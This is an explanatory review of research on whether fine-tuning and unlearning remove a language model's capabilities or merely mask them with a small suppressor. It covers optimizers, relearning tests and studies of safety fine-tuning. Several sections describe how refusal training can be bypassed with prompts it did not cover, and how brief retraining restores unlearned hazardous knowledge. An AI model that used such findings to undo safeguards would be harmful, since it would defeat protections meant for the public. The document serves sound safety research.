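# How the optimizer affects whether fine-tuning removes a capability or only masks it

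## Removal, masking and what an optimizer does

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers use it to teach a model new tasks and to stop it from doing things such as reciting a copyrighted novel or explaining how to culture a pathogen. A model that has stopped doing something may have lost the internal machinery for it, or the machinery may still be there but blocked by a small added change. The difference matters most when other people can train the model further, as anyone can when the weights are public, because very little training can unblock the machinery.

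The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model outputs. Each training step measures the model's error on a batch of examples, called the loss, and computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Two optimizers can start from the same model, use the same data and loss, and reach the same behaviour with different weights, so one might destroy a capability that the other only blocks. Most experiments on this question come from unlearning (fine-tuning meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest) and continual learning (training one network on several tasks in turn), and only a few test safety training itself.

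### Defining the two outcomes

A capability is something a model knows or can do, whether or not it currently shows it. Removal changes the model so that regaining the capability takes about as much training as learning it for the first time. Masking stops the capability from showing but leaves most of what produces it in the weights. A suppressor is the small learned change that does the masking, and researchers have found suppressors in small trained models. Forgetting is a looser term for any drop in performance on earlier material after new training, whether removal or masking caused it.

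These definitions depend on how hard it is to get the capability back. Deeb and Roger (2024) give a stricter one in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their example is the World Health Organization's founding year, 1948. Had the year been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. An unlearning procedure has removed the fact only if the weights it leaves behind would not differ predictably between the two cases. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. The definition is exact, but it fits only facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data, and for a real model researchers can only estimate the mutual information indirectly. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning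 via Information Decomposition* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's internal representations, separating information found only in the original model from "residual knowledge" common to the original and the unlearned one.

*Position* (2026), a paper about loose use of the word "unlearning", uses a different reference point, the model that would have resulted from training without the data in question. The paper argues that a method that deliberately keeps a capability learned from those data may be useful, but is suppression or editing and should not be called unlearning. The definition based on relearning is closely related, since a model that never had the data determines how much training first-time learning takes.

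### What unlearning methods minimize

Unlearning works with a forget set, the data whose effect the model is to lose, and a retain set, the data on which it should go on performing. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, write the usual problem as

minimize over θ: ℓ_f(θ | D_f) + λ ℓ_r(θ | D_r)

Here θ is the model's weights, and D_f and D_r are the forget and retain sets. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model shows less of the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss ℓ_r rises as ordinary performance gets worse. The coefficient λ ≥ 0 sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss.

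Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. GradDiff (gradient difference) reverses the sign of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, so that training makes those texts less probable. NPO (negative preference optimization) adapts a loss meant for pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using the forget data as rejected answers with no preferred ones. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the activations for forget texts at chosen layers towards a random direction, while keeping the activations for other texts near their original values.

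Three benchmarks recur. MUSE tests whether a model has lost the text and content of the Harry Potter books or of a set of BBC news articles. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. TOFU consists of questions and answers about invented authors, so a model can know about them only from fine-tuning.

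None of these losses measures how hard the lost capability would be to regain. Many settings of the weights give the same low loss, and the mechanism behind the capability is gone in some of them and only blocked in others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes this point with information theory. If a model's final decoding stage becomes insensitive to a piece of knowledge, leakage in the output can fall close to zero, while the information in the hidden layers depends on the rest of the network and can stay well above zero.

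### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

The clearest demonstration comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. No test of outputs on such text would have told them apart. Yet when the team trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the copy learned the language much faster than the oracle at every learning rate they tried. A freshly initialized network, trained to copy the same oracle, relearned about as slowly as the oracle itself. The same thing happened in arithmetic, where the skills to be removed were multiplication and division.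 The copy's head start therefore came from its old weights, even though its outputs no longer showed any difference from the oracle's.

Further training of this kind is a relearning test. Lang and colleagues write it as a search for a change δ to the unlearned weights θ_u that minimizes the loss on some relearning data, usually part of the forget set, within a fixed number of steps such as 100. A fast return suggests masking, but Deeb and Roger object that a step count alone has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows whether 50 steps is how long it takes to uncover old knowledge or to teach it afresh.

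The amount of training needed to learn a skill from randomly initialized weights is the wrong baseline for telling masking from removal, because a model can learn a skill it never had with far less training than that. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models on chess games but dropped from the loss every move that answers a check, so the models were never directly trained to escape from check. When the researchers put those moves back into the loss, the models reached the target skill with at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a same-size model needs from initialization. (The share is 3.1–7.5% if one counts 50 preparatory steps that restored the optimizer's stored averages.) By the from-scratch baseline, the skill would have looked masked, but the models had never had it and learned it quickly because of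 their general knowledge of chess.

The fair comparison is therefore with a model that never received the training but is equally good at everything else. Masking does show up in that comparison. Marosi and Antal studied chess models that had learned to escape from check and then lost the skill, either because its training signal stopped or because an unlearning method suppressed it. From the same starting score, never-trained models of equal general ability needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target. Some of the models had been unlearned by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget data. In these, 12 steps of chess training without the relevant moves brought the share of legal escapes back to 0.81–0.91, while never-trained models moved by less than 0.03. For subject–verb agreement in 300-million-parameter models of web text, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7, but neither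 method had pushed that skill down to the never-trained level.

A model can also need more training to relearn a capability than a model that never had it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from a pretraining corpus and counted how many tokens of medical papers each resulting model needed to match the medical loss of an unfiltered one. At about a billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, and adding RMU to filtering raised that only 1.47-fold. A model that had undergone periodic gradient ascent on medical text throughout pretraining needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as the filtered model. Its weights hindered learning the material, so a high token count may reflect an obstacle to training rather than an absence of information. This is why the definition of removal uses "about as much" rather than "at least as much".

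Deeb and Roger avoid part of this problem by splitting the forget set into independent facts, retraining the unlearned model on some of them and testing it on the others, which the retraining could not have taught. Any of the others it then recalls were still in the weights. When they tested unlearning methods on knowledge from pretraining, most of that knowledge came back. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses the same approach with paragraphs about a topic that leave out the answers to the test questions. Such tests can show that knowledge was hidden, but a failure to recover it is weaker evidence that it was removed, because a better attack might have succeeded.

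### The update rules

The simplest optimizer is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. It moves every weight against its gradient:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Here θₜ is the vector of all weights at step t, gₜ the gradient on the current batch, and η the learning rate, a small positive number that scales the move. SGD stores nothing between steps. Momentum adds a memory of earlier gradients:

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + gₜ

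θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η mₜ

β lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a common choice, a gradient keeps about a third of its original weight after ten steps, so the update direction changes gradually even when the loss changes abruptly.

Most language-model training uses Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. It keeps two decaying averages for each weight:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

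θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Adam applies every operation to each weight separately. The first moment m averages past gradients and sets the direction of the step. The second moment v averages their squares and scales the step's size. Both start at zero and would be too small early on, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to get the corrected values m̂ and v̂. The constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. With those values, leaving out the correction would make the first step about three times too long. The two averages and the step count t make up Adam's optimizer state. A squared gradient loses half its influence on v after about 700 steps, while a gradient loses half its influence on m after about 7.

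Because Adam divides by √v̂, multiplying every gradient by ten scales the numerator and denominator equally and leaves the step unchanged, whereas under SGD the step would be ten times as long. Adam's learning rate therefore roughly limits how far any one weight moves in a step, whatever the size of its gradient. A weight whose gradients keep changing sign moves less, because the positive and negative values cancel in m but not in v.

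Strip out Adam's averaging and what remains is sign descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η sign(gₜ)

*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) shows that setting β₁ = β₂ = 0 reduces Adam to sign descent, which moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by exactly η, up or down. Keeping the first moment and taking its sign gives Signum. *Clarifying Shampoo*, by Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues (2026), writes Adam's step as Signum's step times a separate factor for each weight. The factor is near 1 when that weight's gradients agree from batch to batch and near 0 when they are mostly noise. Because the methods are so closely related, sign descent is a convenient stand-in for Adam in calculations by hand.

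Muon carries the idea over to whole matrices. The weights of a layer form a matrix W with a gradient matrix G, and Muon computes

Mₜ = β Mₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Oₜ = NS(Mₜ) ≈ U Vᵀ

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η Oₜ

U and V come from the singular value decomposition M = U Σ Vᵀ, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions (the columns of U and V) and a strength for each (the singular values, on the diagonal of Σ). NS is the Newton–Schulz iteration, a few rounds of matrix multiplication that bring all the strengths close to 1 without changing the directions. Muon stores only M. It applies to the matrices inside a transformer's layers. In the version described in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), AdamW still updates the embeddings, output layer and normalization weights. AdamW is a common variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

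Suppose two weights have gradients of 100 and 1. SGD moves the first a hundred times as far as the second, while sign descent moves both the same distance. Similarly, if a gradient matrix has singular values of 100 and 1, Muon moves the weight matrix about equally along the two corresponding directions. Weights or directions that barely affect the loss therefore move much further, relative to the rest, under sign descent and Muon than under SGD.

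All these rules can serve for full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change, or for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which restricts where the change can go. In its plain form LoRA sets

W = W₀ + BA

and trains only B and A. W₀ is the original matrix of m rows and n columns, which stays frozen. B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and the rank r is small, often 8 or 16. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8 that leaves 65,536 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. As Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, set it out, practitioners also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor, and start with B at zero and A at random values, so that the model begins exactly where pretraining left it.

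### An illustration with two weights

A network with two weights illustrates how the choice of optimizer could affect what survives fine-tuning, though it gives no evidence about language models. Its output is w₁ × w₂, with w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 1 at the start. The weight w₁ is the store, which holds what the network knows, and w₂ is the gate, which lets that knowledge through to the output. The network is then trained to output 0, with the loss ½(w₁w₂)². The gradient is w₁w₂² for the store and w₁²w₂ for the gate, or 5 and 25 at the start. The gate's gradient is five times as large because each weight's gradient is the output times the other weight, and the store is five times as large as the gate.

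Under gradient flow, which is SGD with infinitely small steps, w₁² − w₂² stays constant because both squares shrink at the same rate, 2w₁²w₂² per unit of time. The difference starts at 25 − 1 = 24 and is still 24 when the output reaches 0, so training ends at w₂ = 0 and w₁ = √24 ≈ 4.90. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, derive a general formula for the endpoint of such a two-weight network with any positive target output, and letting the target shrink to 0 gives the same value. Sign descent lowers both weights at the same speed, regardless of the size of their gradients, so by the time the gate has gone from 1 to 0, the store has gone from 5 to 4.

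Both optimizers only mask the capability, since the output is 0 but most of the store remains. If the network is then retrained with gradient flow to produce its old output, only the gate has a gradient at first, because the gate is at 0. That gradient is proportional to w₁, and each unit of gate adds w₁ to the output, so the output's initial speed is proportional to w₁², which is 24 after gradient flow and 16 after sign descent. At (0, 0), where both store and gate are 0, the speed would be zero and relearning would never start without an outside perturbation. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes the loss around that point as nearly flat. But (0, 0) is 5.1 from the starting weights, while the nearest point with zero output, (5, 0), is only 1 away. Both optimizers stop at the first point they reach where the gradient is zero, which is near (5, 0).

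The advantage of sign descent in this example depends on the starting point and the relearning method. If relearning also uses sign descent, the gate moves at a fixed speed, the output's initial speed is proportional to w₁ rather than w₁², and the gap narrows to 4.90 versus 4.

The conservation of w₁² − w₂² also depends on the steps being infinitely small. One SGD step multiplies this quantity by 1 − η²r², where η is the learning rate and r is the current output error. A learning rate of 0.04 takes the network from (5, 1) to (4.8, 0) in a single step, leaving w₁² at about 23, whereas gradient flow leaves it at 24. Larger steps therefore reduce w₁² slightly more. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) finds that this effect is systematic in such networks and always favours flatter solutions, where the loss rises less steeply around the endpoint. In the two-weight case, the curvature of the loss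 at w₂ = 0 is w₁², which also sets the speed of relearning, so flatter solutions relearn more slowly. Momentum changes what is conserved as well. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) derives conserved quantities for linear networks trained with momentum, and these depend on how fast the weights are moving as well as on their values.

Nguyen and Montúfar trained a six-layer character-level language model on Shakespeare with plain SGD for 20,000 steps and tracked the matrix versions of w₁² − w₂² in its attention layers. Many of these drifted less than comparable sums that the law does not cover, especially in the query and key matrices. In the value and output matrices of two layers, they drifted less only for the first 5,000 steps. The law therefore describes SGD fairly well over short stretches, but it does not hold for Adam, which developers use more often, even in the two-weight case.

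### A first approximation of forgetting

The two-weight network is small enough to solve. For a large model the usual tool is an approximation of how much the loss on earlier material rises when fine-tuning changes the weights by Δθ:

forgetting ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

H is the Hessian of the earlier loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction around the old weights. The formula is the second-order term of a Taylor expansion, and the first-order term drops out because the gradient is close to zero at the end of a long training run. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, split the expression into two factors, the squared length of the move and the curvature along it. A move of length 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5 in a direction where the curvature is 100, but by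 only 0.005 where the curvature is 1.

An optimizer can affect both factors by changing how far the weights move and in which directions. The pretraining optimizer also matters because it helped shape the curvature present when fine-tuning begins. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) uses the same expansion layer by layer to argue that fine-tuning causes less forgetting when its updates fit that curvature.

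Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) used this approximation to study continual learning in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*. They bounded forgetting by ½ λ_max ‖Δθ‖², where λ_max is the largest curvature in any direction and ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the move. On altered versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, the bound correlated well with the forgetting they measured. They cautioned that the bound can be loose, and that the average curvature may matter more, because a move in a space of many dimensions rarely lines up with the single sharpest direction. They also noted that a quadratic formula can be arbitrarily wrong for a large enough move.

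The two-weight network shows how soon that can happen. Forgetting there can be measured as the rise in ½(w₁w₂ − 5)², the loss on the old output of 5. The formula predicts a rise of 13.0 for the weights that gradient flow reaches and 18.0 for those that sign descent reaches. The true rise is 12.5 for both, because both give an output of 0. An exact measure of forgetting would therefore be the same for both, although the network initially relearns 1.5 times as fast from the gradient-flow weights as from the sign-descent weights.

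## A suppressor found inside small trained models

It is hard to check whether fine-tuning has destroyed a skill in a large language model, because nobody knows exactly which weights produce that skill. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using small models whose skills they had chosen. They fine-tuned each model on a new task, searched it for the old skill, and counted how many training steps it took to bring that skill back. They did this at several learning rates, so the study is an early test of whether the learning rate affects what survives fine-tuning.

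### Models with known capabilities

The researchers built some of the models with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program counted how often the letter a occurs in a string, and another sorted the letters and returned the fifth largest. Because the weights came from a program rather than from training, the researchers knew how each of these models worked.

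Other models, six-layer transformers with about three million parameters, learned their skills through ordinary training on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar. Such a grammar is a set of random rules that expand symbols into sequences and loosely imitate syntax. A prompt at the start of each string named one of five tasks, such as counting a letter in the last 40 positions. The letter to count was usually a, and the researchers controlled how often it was b instead, from 0.1% of the counting examples in some models to 30% in others.

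They then fine-tuned the models to count b. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a, as before, and adding one. The researchers call a small added step like this a wrapper. If the original capability computes f(x), the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper. The model still computes f(x) but no longer outputs it, so the wrapper acts as a suppressor.

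### Pruning and probing

Pruning means setting weights to zero. To a first approximation, zeroing a weight w changes the loss L by −w × ∂L/∂w. The team calculated this change for the loss on counting a, then zeroed the neurons (here, rows of a weight matrix) with the largest predicted improvement. Zeroing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a in models that had rarely counted b in pretraining and that the team had fine-tuned at a low learning rate. Performance on b fell correspondingly. In the compiled counter, zeroing a single weight raised accuracy on a by more than 60%, but only after fine-tuning on data with the shortcut.

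This is strong evidence of masking. Setting a few neurons to zero cannot teach a network to count, so the counting mechanism that reappeared must have been present before those neurons were zeroed.

The team also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the number of a's from the output of each layer. In most of the fine-tuned models, the probes did about as well as in the original. They did clearly worse only at the higher of the two learning rates tested, and only in models that had rarely counted b in pretraining. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model could still use it to answer.

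In a third test, the researchers gave some models spare task symbols that had only ever meant "count a" in pretraining. After the models were fine-tuned to count b with the ordinary symbol, they failed to count a when the prompt used that symbol, but counted it perfectly when the prompt used a spare one, provided that b had been common enough in pretraining.

### How many steps revived the capability

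Jain and colleagues then trained the models to count *a* again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Their control was a model that had learned to count *b* but never *a*. The control reached perfect accuracy only at the higher learning rate, after about 4,500 steps.

Models that had often counted *b* in pretraining began to count *a* well again after 100 to 1,000 steps, 4.5 to 45 times sooner than the control. Models that had rarely counted *b* needed about 3,000 steps, two thirds as many as the control, so their recovery is much weaker evidence of masking than the pruning result. In these models, fine-tuning had gone a good part of the way towards removing the capability.

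In these runs, fine-tuning had only taught a new skill. The team also tried to delete the old one by training models to give the number of b's when the prompt asked for the number of a's. The old skill came back about as fast as after ordinary fine-tuning, and probes could still find the number of a's.

### Which learning rates damaged the capability

The main text gives the fine-tuning learning rates as a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. The appendix lists 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, against a pretraining rate of 10⁻³, and uses "medium" for a different fraction than the main text does, so the absolute rates are safer to rely on. The table gives percent accuracy on counting a, then on counting b, after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on data without the shortcut.

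| Share of pretraining counts that were of a | Rate 10⁻⁴ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.7 / 100 | 97.5 / 100 | 99.9 / 99.8 |
| 90% | 92.6 / 100 | 85.3 / 99.9 | 100 / 99.5 |
| 99.9% | 9.5 / 100 | 10.2 / 99.8 | 29.0 / 51.8 |

The top row gives the cleanest comparison because all three rates left the model almost perfect at counting b. A tenth of the pretraining rate nearly wiped out its accuracy on a, while a hundredth and a thousandth left it almost unchanged. Models pretrained for a quarter as long showed the same order, with 10.1%, 73.7% and 99.6% accuracy on a. In the middle row, however, 10⁻⁵ did slightly more damage than 10⁻⁴. In the bottom row, the lowest rate preserved more of the old skill, but the model also learned only half of the new one, so part of that rate's advantage comes from learning less.

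These scores measure behaviour, and a score of 14.7% could reflect either masking or removal. Reverse fine-tuning suggests that it was mostly masking. Even after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a smaller learning rate was enough to revive counting a, whatever the mix of fine-tuning data. The pruning results were more mixed. In the models that had almost never counted b, the team found a wrapper that pruning could remove after fine-tuning at 10⁻⁴ only if every example contained the shortcut. At 10⁻⁵ a smaller share of such examples was enough, and at 10⁻⁶ the team found a wrapper with every mix of data. Larger steps had apparently spread the change beyond a few neurons without destroying the underlying capability.

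The compiled models provide the one case in which revival failed. They were never pretrained, so their fine-tuning learning rates can't be compared with a pretraining rate. The team fine-tuned the counter at 10⁻¹ and at 10⁻², on data without the shortcut. Its output then matched the number of b's in 100% and 98.8% of test strings, respectively, and the number of a's in none. Yet reverse fine-tuning at only 10⁻⁴ revived the capability in the 10⁻² version, while reverse fine-tuning at 10⁻³ failed to revive it in the 10⁻¹ version. The two versions also differed in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on other positions in the string. The counter still attended to the a's as well as the b's after fine-tuning at 10⁻², but fine-tuning at 10⁻¹ distorted the original attention pattern.

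A control model that had never counted *a* also failed to learn the task at small learning rates, and succeeded only at 10⁻². So the version fine-tuned at 10⁻¹ behaved as if the capability had been removed. Trying to revive the capability in that version at 10⁻² would have made the comparison with the control exact.

The learning rate at which fine-tuning caused damage also depended on the program. The counter was still recoverable after fine-tuning at 10⁻², but in the model that sorted letters, fine-tuning to find a letter of a different rank disrupted the sorting step at 10⁻³ and above. Only 10⁻⁴ left the sorting intact and changed just the step that reads out the answer, and the model still reached 91.1% on the new task.

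The team also used different optimizers for the two kinds of model: SGD with momentum for the compiled models and AdamW for the trained ones. They chose SGD because the compiled models' sparse weights made training unstable, especially with adaptive optimizers such as Adam. The only failed revival therefore involved both SGD with momentum and weights that no training run would produce, so the study cannot separate the optimizer's effect from the model's.

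### The check on TinyStories

To test the idea on text closer to ordinary language, the researchers pretrained 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by larger language models. Each story came with instructions, some of which asked for a plot twist. The researchers then tried to remove the models' ability to write twists.

The researchers tried three kinds of fine-tuning data. The first left out stories with twists. The second also replaced requests for foreshadowing, an unrelated feature, with requests for a twist. The third added requests for a twist to stories that had none, so that the model learned to ignore the request. They then trained the models on twist stories again, along with a control model that had never seen one in pretraining.

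The first kind of data did little to remove the twists. After fine-tuning, 44% of the stories still had one at the higher learning rate and 69% at the lower, according to a classifier that was right 92% of the time. The third kind worked best, reducing the share to 12%. The control was also at 12%, so the models could be compared from the same starting point. After 30 steps of retraining, the share had risen to 56% in the higher-rate model, 44% in the lower-rate model and 31% in the control. After 300 steps, the shares were 69%, 81% and 44%, respectively. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81%.

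The gap is in the direction that supports masking, but it is modest, and the two learning rates switch order between 30 and 300 steps. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each is based on about 16 stories. The loss on twist stories is a steadier measure, and in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

The higher rate suppressed twists more strongly during fine-tuning and removed slightly more of the information probes could detect. But the probes tested whether a model could recognize a twist in a finished story, and a model might keep that ability while losing some of its skill at writing one.

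### From counting letters to safety training

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues studied refusal rather than counting. They again used three-million-parameter models and an artificial grammar. Whether a request was safe depended on the combination of task and subject, just as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. The model had to carry out safe requests and respond to unsafe ones with a single null symbol, which stood for a refusal.

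They compared three methods: supervised training on the preferred outputs, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, and an unlearning loss that also pushes down the rejected output. In each case they examined the weight change

ΔW = W_safe − W_instruct

where W_instruct is a weight matrix after instruction training and W_safe the same matrix after safety training. In the last two layers, ΔW had two properties. Its outputs pointed mostly in directions that the original matrix hardly used, and it responded strongly to unsafe requests while having almost no effect on safe ones. The team could also dial it up. Using W_instruct + αΔW with α above 1 made the supervised model more resistant to attacks without hurting its performance on safe requests.

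The study used Adam with two learning rates, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. The higher rate produced a more specialized ΔW and a stronger refusal against one attack, in which the prompt combined a safe task with an unsafe one. Under this attack, the DPO model followed the instructions with 31.5% accuracy after training at 10⁻⁴ and 56.1% after training at 10⁻⁵. The model trained with the unlearning loss scored 27.1% and 51.2%. But when another attack expressed the task with a symbol that safety training had not covered, accuracy was between 92% and 100% for every method and rate. The higher learning rate had therefore strengthened the suppressor, but the model could still do the task.

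To check real models, the researchers compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions and found a similar separation between the activations for safe and unsafe requests. The chat versions had also learned to follow instructions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training. The researchers also did not run a relearning test. Their evidence for masking comes from the shape of the weight change and from prompts that bypass it.

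Two later reviews applied this finding to safety training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites the counting study as one of several suggesting that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits, and infers that training a model to refuse harmful requests "may be cheaply undone". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites both studies for the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "suppressive behavioural 'wrapper'" over existing capabilities. This fairly summarizes what the two teams argued, but neither team measured how fast a large model relearns a capability after safety training.

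The survey also mentions learning rates, batch sizes and step counts, but as choices that affect whether later fine-tuning undoes the wrapper. The summary omits the 2023 learning-rate result, which concerns the fine-tuning that creates the wrapper.

### What the small models leave open

The biggest weakness in the analogy with safety training is the choice of data. In the runs with the shortcut, counting a's and adding one was the easiest way to fit the new data, so fine-tuning rewarded the model for keeping the old skill. Refusal training requires a model to recognize a request for bomb instructions, but it doesn't reward the model for being able to write them. The runs in which the team trained models to give wrong answers are a closer match, and the skill survived there too. But those models still had to answer with a count, so much of the machinery remained useful.

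Counting one letter is a single skill with a single right answer, whereas knowing how to culture a pathogen involves many facts and procedures. Fine-tuning could remove some of these while masking others. A relearning test of the whole capability would then give an intermediate result, and pruning a few neurons might recover only part of the knowledge.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) partly supports this picture in larger models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, whose refusals fine-tuning had disrupted. A probe for whether a request was harmful still scored 0.98, while the score of a probe for whether the model would refuse collapsed. Fine-tuning can thus change a model's decision without removing the recognition behind it. But these probes did not measure whether the model kept the knowledge needed to carry out a harmful request.

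The apparent size of a change also depends on how it is measured. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning barely altered the overall geometry of a model's activations but substantially changed the sparse features they break down into, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Safety training, unlike the other tasks tested, disrupted the earlier layers most, whereas the 2024 analysis of ΔW had concentrated on the last two layers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accordingly accepts that some refusal behaviour is modular, but not that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

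## How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

Jain and colleagues could search their three-million-parameter models for a skill they had put there. In models a thousand times larger, researchers seldom know where a fact is stored, so they mostly rely on relearning tests. The results depend on the retraining data, the held-out questions, the number of training steps and the learning rate. If a test is badly designed, researchers can mistake masking for removal, or new learning for recovery.

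### Testing facts that the retraining leaves out

In their 2024 test, Deeb and Roger retrained an unlearned model on some facts and questioned it about others. They used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and several collections of facts, including one that paired major twentieth-century events with their years. After making the model unlearn a whole collection, they retrained it on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others.

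The retraining could not teach the model the held-out answers, because the year of one event does not reveal the year of another. It could still uncover them, because the unlearning had acted on all the questions together. If a single mechanism suppresses all the answers, training that reverses its effect on some of them may also restore the rest.

Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out questions after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods they tried (gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers) in models whose accuracy on other material had fallen by no more than 5%. With RMU, much of the knowledge of the years in which events happened came back even after unlearning so aggressive that accuracy on other material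 had dropped to 25%, so RMU's failure to remove these facts was not due to the need to protect other knowledge.

The ratio slightly overstates recovery, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%. That is about four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge would still be in place.

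The researchers also ran the test on a model that they knew still held the facts. They taught the model randomly generated birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them while training only the second half, so the unlearning could not change the layers that held the facts. Accuracy on those birthdays was 35% after unlearning, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect masking, but it might miss facts that a method had hidden one by one in separate parts of the network, since uncovering some would not uncover the rest.

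When Deeb and Roger taught and unlearned the birthdays without freezing any layers, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so the test could detect little remaining knowledge after either of those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to reverse than knowledge from pretraining. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, whose invented authors appear only in the fine-tuning data, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

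### When retraining teaches something new

The argument from held-out facts fails if the retraining data help a model guess those facts. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, using Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. They trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about the fictitious authors in TOFU and tested it on other such questions. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it could not have had any knowledge of these authors to recover. The questions evidently share patterns that make the right option easier to pick.

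Comparison with a model never trained on the facts would reveal such gains. Deeb and Roger had such a control for the birthdays, but there is no version of Llama 3 trained without text about the twentieth century. For knowledge from pretraining, the argument for masking has to rest on how independent the facts are of each other and how quickly they return.

Feng and colleagues cite a result by Łucki and colleagues, who used RMU to lower a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set brought accuracy back to 62.4%. Five examples on other topics cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand biology questions, so nearly all of that knowledge must have survived.

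Feng and colleagues also found that relearning usually took fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. For instance, a model unlearned on multiple-choice questions tended to recover faster from multiple-choice questions than from running text. A tester who does not know how the unlearning was done may therefore retrain on a different format and underestimate how much knowledge remains.

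### Benign relearning

*Benign relearning* is the return of lost knowledge after training on data that do not contain it. In one experiment in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), an early demonstration, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. BLUR, a later benchmark paper, attributed the effect to topic, with more knowledge returning when the retraining text was closer in subject to the unlearned material.

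In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two problems with that conclusion. BLUR's retraining sets differed in size, so some models had taken more steps than others, and recovery often peaked partway through a run and then fell. When the team gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score from each run, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. Even *Lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler text, restored knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as passages about Harry did.

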